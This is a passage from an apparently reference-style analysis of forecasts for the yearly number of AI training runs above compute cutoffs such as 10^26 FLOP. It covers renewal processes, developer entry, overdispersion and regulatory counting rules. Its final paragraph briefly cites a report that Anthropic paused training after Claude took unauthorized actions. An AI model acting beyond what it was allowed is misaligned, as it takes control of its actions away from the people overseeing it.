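Most of the excess in the middle band comes from 2021 and 2022. Over those two years combined, the top, middle and bottom bands contain 9, 26 and 14 runs. Developers may have been copying the scale of GPT-3. Jurassic-1-Jumbo, for example, was only slightly larger. A run of GPT-3's size was about a sixth of the largest run of 2021 and a ninth of the largest run of 2022, which puts it in the middle band in both years. Neither forecasting model accounts for developers who aim for a size that someone else has already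 reached.

Errors in the data could also have produced part of the pattern. Each band spans a factor of 3.2, only slightly more than the factor of three within which Epoch AI considers its confident estimates accurate. An error in the estimate for a year's largest run is worse, because it shifts all of that year's cutoffs. A lower figure for FLAN, the largest run of 2021, would move many 2021 runs up a band. The lowest band may also have too few runs, because the notable-model data become less complete further from the frontier.

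If the 77 runs were independent, a misfit this large would occur by chance about once in 37 trials under the budget model and once in 20,000 under the exponential tail with β = 1.8 (a chi-squared calculation made for this reference). These odds overstate the evidence against both models, because runs in the same year share one largest run and developers influence one another's choice of size. The data therefore contain much less information than 77 independent draws would.

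The result also depends on which years the test includes. The years 2020 and 2023 together had 8, 18 and 28 runs within the three distances, a ratio of 1:2.3:3.5. Both the budget model and the exponential tail with β = 1.8 are compatible with those numbers.

Four years of data are also too few to estimate the average level precisely. Under an exponential tail, the number of runs within a given distance of the year's largest has a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. The four-year average of 13.3 runs within one order of magnitude is therefore uncertain by nearly half in either direction, so β could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2. Measuring that average to within 20% would take more than 20 years of data.

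## Training runs as a renewal process

Developers start large training runs in a cycle. They build a cluster, train on it for months, release a model and prepare the next one. The near-record formulas leave out this cycle because they assume that runs arrive at random, as a Poisson process. A renewal process can represent it because it allows more regular waits between runs.

### The case for a regular cadence

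A run that occupies a developer's whole cluster has to finish before the next one can start there, so its length sets a minimum time between runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. A cluster that does only nine-month runs completes four every three years, so a developer that wants more frequent runs must split its cluster or build another.

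Budgets and release cycles also space the runs out. A company that pays for one generation of models at a time can't begin the next until it has the money. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, put the interval between generations at one to two years. It says planning starts soon after the previous release, and engineers first work out improvements to the model's structure, training and data. More recent intervals have been shorter. The release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists xAI's Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, Grok-3 188 days later and Grok 4 another 142 days after that, a pace of about two flagship models a year.

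Two waits are too few to establish that a developer finishes runs at regular intervals, and release dates are only a rough guide to when runs finish. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measures cadence separately for eight frontier labs, but it counts the months between benchmark advances, not between training runs. No published forecast of training runs appears to use a renewal process, so the model is only a candidate here.

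### From waits to counts

Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be the waits between one developer's large runs. In a renewal process they are independent and share one distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The nth run finishes at time

S(n) = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

and N(t), the number of runs finished by time t, is at least n exactly when S(n) is no later than t. The name comes from the fact that the process starts afresh after every event. If the waits have an exponential distribution, the renewal process is a Poisson process with a constant rate.

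The elementary renewal theorem gives the long-run average number of events per year:

E[N(t)] / t → 1/μ

*Notes on Renewal Processes* (Kaplan, 2025) explains this informally. If runs take μ years each on average, E[N(t)] runs take about μ × E[N(t)] years, which must roughly equal t. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, so a developer with an average wait of six months will average two runs a year over a long period, whether its waits are all alike or very uneven.

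The expected number of runs per year can rise briefly at the start. In one of Kaplan's examples, the waits are spread evenly from zero to one unit of time. If that unit is a year, a developer that has just finished a run can expect 1.72 more in the next year, 1.95 in the year after that, and very close to 2 in each later year (the last two figures were calculated for this reference). An analyst who saw only the first two years might mistake the rise for lasting growth.

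The variance depends on how regular the waits are. Ross (2005), in *Renewal Theory bits and pieces*, measures this by the coefficient of variation, c = σ/μ. Over a long period,

Var N(t) ≈ (t/μ) × c²

Exponential waits have a c of 1, so the variance of the number of runs equals the mean, as in a Poisson process. If waits average six months with a standard deviation of two months, c is 1/3 and the variance is about a ninth of the mean. Over ten years, a developer with these waits finishes about 20 runs with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 4.5 under a Poisson process.

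Over a single year the advantage is smaller, because the count also depends on where each developer is in its cycle. The next table, calculated for this reference, gives the annual count for six independent developers that each average two runs a year. It assumes that each developer has been running for a long time and, in the middle row, that waits have a gamma distribution.

| Waits | c | Mean annual count | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of years |
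|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Poisson) | 1 | 12 | 3.5 | 6–19 |
| Six months, give or take two | 1/3 | 12 | 1.5 | 9–15 |
| Exactly six months | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If developers are this regular, a Poisson forecast of 12 runs has an interval about twice as wide as it needs to be. But a developer that releases three models in quick succession and then pauses for two years has a c above 1, which makes its count less predictable than a Poisson count.

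Whatever the value of c, the mean annual count settles at 1/μ per developer, so the cumulative count grows linearly. A renewal process with a fixed distribution of waits therefore can't produce lasting superlinear growth. Matching the rising count above a fixed cutoff requires changing the model, and there are several possible changes.

### Adding developers together

The simplest extension is to add up the processes of several developers. If developer j has a mean wait of μⱼ, the combined rate is

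1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μₘ

for m developers. This is higher than the rate of any one developer but just as constant, so the annual count is still flat.

Adding processes does change the pattern of waits. *A large sample property in approximating the superposition of i.i.d. point processes* (2019) notes that a sum of renewal processes is not itself a renewal process unless the components are Poisson, and that its exact behaviour is generally hard to derive. But by the Palm–Khintchine theorem, the sum of many independent renewal processes is close to a Poisson process if each contributes only rare events. When dozens of developers each finish a large run every few years, the next run could come from any of them, and the date of the last run gives little information about the date of the next.

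For annual counts, the theorem justifies treating all large runs as a Poisson process only if each developer rarely finishes a run within a year. The six developers in the table each finish two runs a year. The variance of their combined count is 96% of the mean over a week, which is almost Poisson, but 83% over a month and only 19% over a year (calculated for this reference). Adding developers with the same cadence leaves these percentages unchanged.

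*Poisson process approximation for dependent superposition of point processes* (Chen and Xia, 2009) derives upper bounds on the error of the Poisson approximation. The bound for annual counts shrinks as each developer's runs become rarer, but it doesn't shrink towards zero as more developers join if each averages two runs a year.

Wireless networks also behave differently over short and long periods. Cho and Jiang (2009), in *Fundamentals of the Backoff Process in 802.11*, study the random delays that devices insert before transmitting. The combined transmissions of many devices look like a Poisson process on ordinary time-scales, but on coarse time-scales they stay correlated for a long time because some individual delays are extremely long. Developers that train models at regular intervals would depart from the Poisson pattern in the opposite direction, with yearly totals that vary less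 than in a Poisson process. In both cases, a Poisson model fitted to short intervals can give the wrong uncertainty for a longer one.

### New developers

Suppose that D₀ developers each finish r runs a year and that e new ones enter each year with the same cadence. The expected annual rate after t years is

r × (D₀ + e × t)

This rises linearly, so the cumulative count has a t² term. Kaplan derives the same formula for the total income of an investor who starts new projects at random dates, each earning money at a constant rate. The t² term appears because both the number of projects and the time each has been earning keep growing. For training runs, each developer corresponds to a project and its runs correspond to the income.

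Each entrant permanently adds r runs a year, so entry can produce lasting superlinear growth even if no developer starts runs more often and no run gets larger. If developers also leave, e is the number of entrants minus departures, and the superlinear growth stops when the two are equal. If the number of developers grows by a constant percentage instead of a constant number, the annual count grows exponentially.

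### A rising chance of passing the cutoff

To bring in a cutoff, a forecaster keeps each run with probability p(t), its chance of exceeding the cutoff, and drops the rest. As with Poisson arrivals, this multiplies the rate by p(t), so the rate for D developers is

D × r × p(t)

While few runs exceed the cutoff, upward drift in run size may double or triple p(t) in a year. But p(t) can't exceed 1, so the annual count of runs above the cutoff levels off at D × r.

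Dropping runs also removes most of the benefit of regular waits. If each run passes independently, the variance of the number kept is

p² × V + p × (1 − p) × E

where E and V are the mean and variance of the number of all large runs. For the six regular developers, E is 12 and V is 2.3. At p = 0.1, the variance of the count above the cutoff is 92% of its mean, so a Poisson forecast is nearly right. At p = 0.5 it is 60%, and at p = 0.9 it is 27% (calculated for this reference). A regular cadence therefore says little about a new cutoff that few runs reach, and much more about an old one that most large runs exceed.

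### Waits that shrink with every run

In 1988 Lam introduced the geometric process, in which each wait tends to be shorter or longer than the last by a constant factor. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, define it for machines that fail and undergo repair. If F(x) is the probability that the first wait is no longer than x, then for the ith wait this probability is

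F(ρ^(i−1) × x)

The waits are still independent, but the mean of the ith wait is μ/ρ^(i−1). When ρ = 1, this is an ordinary renewal process. When ρ is above 1, the waits get shorter on average, like the times between failures of a machine that is wearing out. For a developer, this would mean that it is getting faster.

This produces superlinear growth, but far too much of it. The mean waits form a geometric series with a finite sum:

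μ + μ/ρ + μ/ρ² + … = μ × ρ/(ρ − 1)

With a first wait of six months and a ρ of 1.1, each wait is 9% shorter than the last, and the waits sum to 5.5 years. If every wait equals its mean, the developer finishes 2, 2, 4, 5 and 12 runs in the first five years and an infinite number in the following six months. Random waits make this worse, because a string of very short ones can bring the total below 5.5 years. Finkelstein (2010), in *A note on converging geometric-type processes*, proves that the expected number of events is infinite in every time interval.

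Hardware limits how fast a developer can finish runs, so any such acceleration has to stop. The geometric process could still describe a few years of it if the waits are shrinking. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a blog post, counted 8 flagship releases from seven labs in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025. But *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026), a less formal analysis from June, found that two labs were speeding up and three were not.

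Model releases are also an unreliable substitute for training runs. In early 2026, Segreto's seven labs averaged one flagship release each about every eight weeks, a much shorter interval than a nine-month run. Developers can train several models at once, but many of these releases probably came from further training of an existing model.

Short histories make ρ hard to estimate. If waits are exponential and a developer's ρ is 1.1, a theorem by Wu and colleagues implies that an estimate of ρ from ten waits would have a standard error of about 0.12 (calculated for this reference). That is too imprecise to distinguish this developer, whose average wait shrinks by 9% each time, from one whose average wait stays the same. With more regular waits, at c = 1/3, the standard error would be about 0.04.

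### Rates that follow a trend

Reliability engineers often make the rate a function of time instead of changing each wait. The simplest version is a Poisson process whose expected cumulative count follows a power law. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the count and the rate in a form equivalent to

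M(t) = w × t^b and m(t) = w × b × t^(b−1)

Here w is the expected count after one year. At b = 1 the rate is constant, at b = 2 the annual count rises linearly, and above 2 it curves upward. Engineers mostly use the formula with b below 1, for products that fail less often as faults are fixed. According to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, 1 − b is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in industrial tests. Modeling training runs above a fixed cutoff would require a b well above 1.

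The power law reproduces the budget forecast closely. With w = 7, b = 1.77 and time measured from the start of 2025, it gives expected totals of 7, 24, 49 and 81 models at the end of each year from 2025 to 2028. These match Kumar and Manning's medians above 10^26 FLOP in every year except 2027, when its total is two too high. The close fit does not support the renewal approach over the budget model, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit four points on a smooth line whatever produced them.

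The trend-renewal process combines a changing rate with regular waits. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, defines it by a change of clock. Let λ(t) be a trend function and Λ(t) the area under it up to time t. If the runs finish at times T₁, T₂ and so on, the differences

Λ(Tᵢ) − Λ(Tᵢ₋₁)

are independent and share one distribution, usually with a mean of 1. In other words, the events keep a steady rhythm on a clock that runs faster as λ(t) increases. With a constant λ this is an ordinary renewal process, and with an exponential distribution it is a Poisson process with a changing rate.

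Lindqvist's example is a tractor whose owner replaces the engine at each failure but never services the rest. Each new engine restarts the cycle, but wear elsewhere makes the cycles shorter. A developer could behave similarly if every run starts a new cycle while a growing supply of chips shortens the cycles. Over long periods, the expected count is about Λ(t) and the variance is about c² × Λ(t), so the count can grow superlinearly and still have a tighter forecast than under a Poisson process. Unlike the geometric process, this process doesn't reach an infinite count in a finite time as long as Λ(t) stays finite.

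However, the trend-renewal process needs λ(t) as an input, and renewal theory does not determine λ(t). A forecaster has to get it from past counts or from a model of chips, money and run sizes. The process is therefore most useful for putting an interval around a forecast whose trend comes from somewhere else.

Lindqvist describes a common procedure in which an analyst tests the waits for a trend, then uses a renewal process if there is none and a Poisson process with a changing rate otherwise. The test can miss a slow trend. In a 1963 study of air-conditioning failures on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft, Proschan found no significant trend within individual aircraft, but Lindqvist reports a slight trend (b = 1.16) from a later model fitted to all the aircraft together.

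Proschan's data also show why an analyst should not pool waits from different developers. Each aircraft's waits between failures looked exponential, but the aircraft failed at different rates, and the pooled waits did not fit a single exponential distribution. Pooling a developer that finishes a run every four months with one that finishes a run every eighteen months would make both look less regular than they are.

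### Six developers and a cutoff of 10^26

The following example, calculated for this reference with invented inputs, compares the effects of new developers entering and of each run becoming more likely to exceed the cutoff. Six developers each finish two large runs a year. In the first year, 10% of runs exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the odds of exceeding it then triple every year. This is equivalent to the typical run's compute growing 4.6-fold a year if the logarithms of run sizes follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude. One new developer enters at the start of each year after the first, and also finishes two runs a year with the same chance of exceeding the cutoff. The last four columns give the expected number of runs above the cutoff in each year.

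| Year | Chance of passing | Neither change | Entry only | Rising chance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 96% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| 7 | 99% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 23.7 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 25.9 |

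At first, the yearly count of runs above the cutoff grows mainly because later runs are more likely to exceed it. From year 1 to year 4, this rising chance multiplies the count by 7.5, while the entry of new developers multiplies it by 1.5. Without new developers, the count would level off at 12 runs a year, the arrival rate of runs from the six original developers. Its yearly increase would be largest when about half the runs exceed the cutoff, and would fall to a tenth of a run by year 8.

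New developers add few qualifying runs while most runs fall short of the cutoff. If each run has a 10% chance of passing, a new developer adds only 0.2 qualifying runs a year, but this rises to almost two once most runs pass. In the last column, the yearly increase peaks at 5.5 runs and then falls towards two, the number of runs one new developer does in a year. Real entrants may start with smaller runs than established developers, in which case they would add qualifying runs later.

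Regular waits reduce the standard deviation of the combined count much only in the later years. If waits are six months, give or take two, the standard deviation is 1.05 in year 1, compared with 1.10 under a Poisson process. In year 8, it is 2.3, compared with 5.1.

The example's totals are far below the published forecasts. If year 1 is 2025, the combined case gives about 5 runs by the end of 2026 and 44 by the end of 2029, compared with about 30 and 235 in Epoch AI's median scenario. Even if every run in the example had exceeded the cutoff from the first day, the totals would be only 26 and 80, so Epoch AI's forecast requires many more developers or many more runs from each.

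The budget model has a similar requirement, although it doesn't represent developers explicitly. At k = 1, its annual count of runs above a fixed cutoff rises by 8.9 every year without levelling off. Once nearly all large runs exceed the cutoff, that rise could continue only if four or five new developers with this cadence entered each year, or if existing developers finished runs more often.

The chance that a run passes a relative cutoff can stay constant however fast training compute grows. If half of all large runs come within a factor of ten of the frontier, the original six developers produce six such runs every year. The renewal model can therefore produce a flat count near the frontier and a rising count above 10^26. If one developer enters each year, the count near the frontier rises from 6 in year 1 to 13 in year 8, an average of 12% a year. That is close to the 11% in Epoch AI's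 data and faster than Kumar and Manning's nearly flat forecast. In the exponential-tail model, extra runs push the frontier up, which cancels their effect on this count. This doesn't happen in the renewal model because it treats the frontier as given.

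## Whether growth comes from larger runs, more runs or more developers

The number of training runs above a fixed compute cutoff each year can rise because runs get larger, each developer finishes more runs, or more developers train models. In the budget model and record theory, the rise comes mainly from growth in run size, while renewal models also allow for more frequent runs and new developers.

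### Separating the three parts

Let D be the number of developers that finish at least one run in a year, r the average number of runs each of them finishes, and p the share of those runs that exceed the cutoff. The annual count is then

n = D × r × p

The growth factor of the count is the product of the growth factors of D, r and p. On a logarithmic scale the three add up, so each accounts for a definite share of the total. The numbers below are invented.

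| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (D) | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Runs per developer (r) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 15% |
| Share of runs above the cutoff (p) | 5% | 15% | 3 | 73% |
| Annual count (n) | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |

Without logarithms, the shares would be ambiguous. Changing one part at a time adds 0.4, 0.5 and 4 runs, or 4.9 in total, but the count rises by 7. The other 2.1 runs appear only when the parts change together.

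### Larger runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of four- to fivefold a year among all notable models, and about the same among the top models within individual leading companies. The company-level result is evidence that growth came more from existing developers making their runs larger than from new developers entering. If newcomers with bigger clusters had caused most of the growth, runs within each established company would have grown more slowly than the frontier.

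The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the supply of AI chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The yearly growth factor for the largest runs is about 1.5 times that for capacity. Longer training explains most of the difference, because training time has grown 1.4-fold a year.

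Growth from longer training runs will end when runs reach the practical limit of about nine months. Without it, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. In the budget formula with k at 1 and L at 0.158, the annual count above a fixed cutoff would rise by 8.1 runs a year instead of 10.2 (calculated for this reference).

Growth in the chip supply may be slowing too. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, see signs of a further slowdown but note that it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

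The fivefold figure is also weak evidence about 2026, because Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

### More runs

The evidence for growth in the number of runs is mixed. In Epoch AI's data, the number of notable models with compute estimates grew 18% a year from 2010 to 2024, but it has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes the fall mostly to gaps in the data, including reporting lag, but says part of it may be real. For its aggressive scenario, it assumes the whole fall is a reporting effect and extends the 25% annual growth of 2010 to 2021. Growth since 2010 is only 12% a year if base models without compute estimates are included.

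Stanford HAI uses a later snapshot of the same database, from February 2026, which contains 119 notable models from 2023, 98 from 2024 and 95 from 2025. The number fell in every major region in 2025. These totals may rise as Epoch AI adds older models, but so far they don't show 18% growth.

The total number of notable models is a poor guide to the number of large runs. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025, and universities alone produced one. If universities stop releasing small models, the total number of runs falls and the share above a high cutoff rises, but the count above the cutoff stays the same. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, many of which probably share a base model.

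Even if the number of runs had grown by 18% a year, that growth would explain little of the recent rise in runs above 10^25 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 18% growth is about an eighth of a fourfold rise.

### More developers

The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. The table, compiled for this reference from that list and the models' release dates, shows when they passed each cutoff. It includes 17 models from 2024, slightly fewer than the about 20 in earlier data.

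| | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models above 10^25 FLOP | 4 | 17 | 12 |
| Developers of those models | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Models per developer | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Developers above 10^25 FLOP to date | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Developers above 10^26 FLOP to date | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two developers above 10^26 FLOP are xAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic's inclusion is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 in its notes.

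From 2023 to 2024, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rose 4.25-fold. The number of developers behind them rose 3.7-fold, which accounts for 90% of the increase in models on a logarithmic scale. This seems to strongly support a renewal model with entry.

But most of those developers were not new. Eight passed 10^25 FLOP for the first time in 2024: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Kumar and Manning name only two of them, xAI and Mistral, as relative newcomers. Meta (then Facebook) and Nvidia held the record for the largest run in 2018 and 2019. When an existing developer's runs grow past the cutoff, p rises and D stays the same.

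Stanford HAI's totals lead to a similar conclusion. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of notable models fell by 18%, while the share above 10^25 FLOP rose from about 3% to 17%. The shares are approximate because the totals include variants that Epoch AI's list mostly leaves out. But larger runs account for more than the whole increase in models above 10^25 FLOP, since the total number of models fell.

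The largest run didn't grow in 2024, so this increase came from other developers catching up. The budget model can explain it only by a change in how developers divided their compute. With k at 1, the formula gives between three and four runs above 10^25 FLOP in 2024 if L stays at its 2023 level of 37%, and 13 if L is 10%, close to its actual value that year. The exponential-tail model explains the increase more naturally, because its whole distribution of sizes shifts upward even in years when no run sets a record.

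In the first half of 2025, growth came more from extra models per developer than from new developers. Five of the six developers had passed the cutoff before, and the six released two models each. Some of these models may not have involved a new large run, because Epoch AI says OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably built on other frontier models.

More developers will be able to afford a run above a fixed cutoff as chips improve. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 23,000 H100s, which would have cost about $830 million at the start of 2025 (calculated for this reference). Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the hardware cost of such a run falls by about a third each year.

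The evidence points towards fewer developers at the frontier. According to Epoch AI, five companies' AI labs represented the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, which left enough chips for other organisations to enter. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share, and Anthropic has agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the data centre where xAI trained Grok-3. New developers could therefore keep raising the number of runs above 10^26 FLOP while fewer developers train models near the size of the largest run.

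### The disagreement over runs near the frontier

Kumar and Manning count an average of 13 models a year from 2020 to 2023 that were within one order of magnitude of the largest, and they forecast that the count will stay near that level. Epoch AI's historical median is only three, with 11% annual growth. Both use Epoch AI's notable-model data.

The difference in periods explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's median covers 2010 to 2024, when the count was generally rising. Working back from 11 models in 2030, assuming growth of 11% a year, gives an average of 4.6 models for 2020 to 2023.

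Another part of the gap comes from what each source counts as a model. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. Kumar and Manning's data include at least some of these versions separately, such as Minerva, their largest model of 2022. When Epoch AI wrote its forecast, it had compute estimates for 44 base models from 2023. Its current table of notable models has estimates for 64 models from that year. If versions of other models explain that whole difference and are equally common near the frontier, removing them would reduce Kumar and Manning's average to about nine.

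| Runs within one order of magnitude of the largest | Per year |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median for 2010–2024 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, trend line for 2020–2023 | 4.6 |
| Kumar and Manning, 2020–2023, without versions of other models | 9 |
| Kumar and Manning, 2020–2023, as published | 13.3 |

A twofold gap remains, and the different definitions of the cutoff make it harder to explain. Epoch AI compares each model with the largest run up to that time, while Kumar and Manning compare it with the largest run of the same year. The largest run of each year from 2020 to 2023 set a new record, so Kumar and Manning's test was at least as strict, and no more models should have passed it than passed Epoch AI's.

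The trend line probably explains much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI notes a rapid increase from 2019 to 2024, which a single growth rate starting in 2010 would understate. Outliers may also have lowered the earlier counts. Kumar and Manning removed the AlphaGo family of Go-playing systems from their data. If Epoch AI kept the old, much higher estimates for those systems, those estimates would have raised the relative cutoff above most models from 2018 and 2019.

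Data for 2024 favour the higher level. Fourteen models from that year on Epoch AI's list have compute estimates, and all used more than a tenth of the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest run at the time. Epoch AI's trend line gives only six such models for that year. The true number is probably higher than fourteen, because the list omits models between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

A forecast for the next few years should therefore start from roughly 10 to 15 runs a year. The growth rate is much less certain because the counts for 2020 to 2023 and the partial count for 2024 show no clear trend. If the two projections continued unchanged, Epoch AI's would reach Kumar and Manning's in about 2033.

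A single run can still change how many models a cutoff set relative to the frontier covers. None of the 14 models from 2024 used even a tenth of Grok-3's compute. An agency that covered only models within one order of magnitude of the frontier would no longer have covered any of them after Grok-3 came out in February 2025.

### Compute used outside the largest runs

The budget model links the size of runs to total compute, but the two are only loosely related. Epoch AI's estimates imply that an average of about ten million H100-equivalents were operating during 2025. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second each, those chips could have done about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 0.3% of that (calculated for this reference).

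Kumar and Manning's baseline implies a share 20 times as high, about 6%, because they assign 40% of AI compute to training released models and a median of about 16% of that to the largest run. An error in this share has little effect on their forecast, because the forecast starts from roughly the right number of runs. But if the true share is as small as the lower figure, developers can make the largest run much larger or smaller without any change in the chip supply.

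Denain and Wu found that much of developers' compute goes to experiments and other research rather than final runs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to disclose how it allocates compute. Regular figures like these from several companies would show whether the share going to final runs is falling.

Inference also competes with training for compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply. Better chips have eased some of the pressure. By November, capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

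The count would grow more slowly if developers used a falling share of their compute for final runs. Suppose their compute quadruples every year while that share halves. Their runs then only double in size each year, and at k = 1 and L = 0.158 the annual count above a fixed cutoff rises by 4.4 runs a year instead of 8.8 (calculated for this reference). If the share fell faster than the budget grew, runs would shrink, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.

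Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts as one run. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a second stage of training, in which a model that has already learned from text learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. A developer can put one pretrained model through this stage several times to make different models.

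Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and makes two models from it, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning for each. California's law adds the original run's compute to that of later training, so each model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and exceeds the 10^26 cutoff. The developer used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP altogether, which is enough for only one run above the cutoff under the budget model, because the budget includes the shared pretraining once.

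Epoch AI's rule would count the two as one model. Epoch AI notes, however, that EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Both would qualify as distinct here. If reinforcement learning keeps growing relative to pretraining, the number of regulated models could rise faster than the number of base models, which the published forecasts estimate.

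Developers could also move compute back into very large runs. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 5 × 10^14 operations per second per H100-equivalent, it could complete a run of about 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, 13 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

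## Whether runs are independent of one another and of the cutoff

All three approaches usually assume that training runs do not influence one another and that the cutoff does not influence the runs. If runs influence one another, a forecast can have the right average but the wrong interval. If developers react to the cutoff, or legislators move it, the average can be wrong too. The calculations below are this reference's own unless the text names a source.

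### What dependence does to an interval

Suppose developers finish n runs in a year, each with probability p of passing a cutoff, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs. The variance of the annual count is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If each of 50 runs has probability p = 0.3 of exceeding the cutoff, the expected count is 15. The standard deviation is 3.2 if the runs are independent. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of runs raises it to 6.0, because there are 1,225 pairs and each adds a little variance. A correlation of −0.01 lowers it to 2.3. A fixed supply of chips tends to make the correlation negative, since a very large run leaves less compute for the others.

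Statisticians call a count overdispersed if its variance exceeds its mean, which is what the variance would equal in a Poisson process. One common cause is a shared random rate. Something that affects every developer, such as a late chip generation, sets the rate for the year, and runs then arrive independently at that rate. If the rate has mean μ and a standard deviation of v × μ, the variance of the count is

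μ + v² × μ²

If the rate is fixed at 15 runs a year, the 96% range is 8–23 runs. If the rate instead follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 30% of that mean, the range widens to 5–28 runs.

The second term matters more as counts grow. For an expected count of 165, Poisson variation alone gives a standard deviation of 13, or 8% of the mean. A shared rate with v = 0.3 raises the standard deviation to 51, or 31% of the mean.

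Kumar and Manning's simulation includes this kind of dependence, because all the runs in a simulated year share the same k, L and compute growth. Its 90% interval for models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 103 to 306, whereas a Poisson count with a mean of 165 would have an interval of about 144 to 186. Above 10^26 FLOP, the simulation's interval is 45 to 148 and the Poisson interval is about 66 to 96. A shared rate with v = 0.37 would give intervals roughly as wide as the simulation's, so most of their width comes from uncertain inputs and very little from chance differences between runs.

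Shared variation also cancels most of the benefit of regular waits. In year 8 of the six-developer example, regular waits reduced the standard deviation from 5.1 to 2.3 runs. If all developers' rates also vary together by 30%, regular waits reduce it only from about 9.3 to 8.1 runs.

### How runs affect one another

New chips reach many developers at about the same time. Even the chips Google designs itself need the same advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's, so a shortage of either can delay runs across the industry. Developers may also plan the size of a run around a particular generation of chips. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's next large run will suit 2027 hardware and use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

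A single developer's models can depend on one another even more directly. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. California's rule adds the compute of the stages together, so if the base run exceeds the cutoff, every later version does too. If base runs follow a Poisson process, and half of them lead to one model and half to three, the variance in the number of models is 2.5 times the mean. Counting base runs instead, as Epoch AI does, removes this source of overdispersion.

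Competition affects the timing of releases more than their number. A developer that brings a release forward from January to the previous December because of a rival adds one model to the earlier year's count and takes one from the later year's. Large runs take months to plan and complete, so a rival's release can prompt an additional run only after a long lag. Developers also copy the scale of one another's runs, as several seem to have done after GPT-3, so their chances of passing a cutoff rise together.

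Delays now also affect runs at more than one company at the same time. By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training and some releases, though neither had stopped entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had moved pretraining researchers to security and safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry attributed the two companies' pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development.

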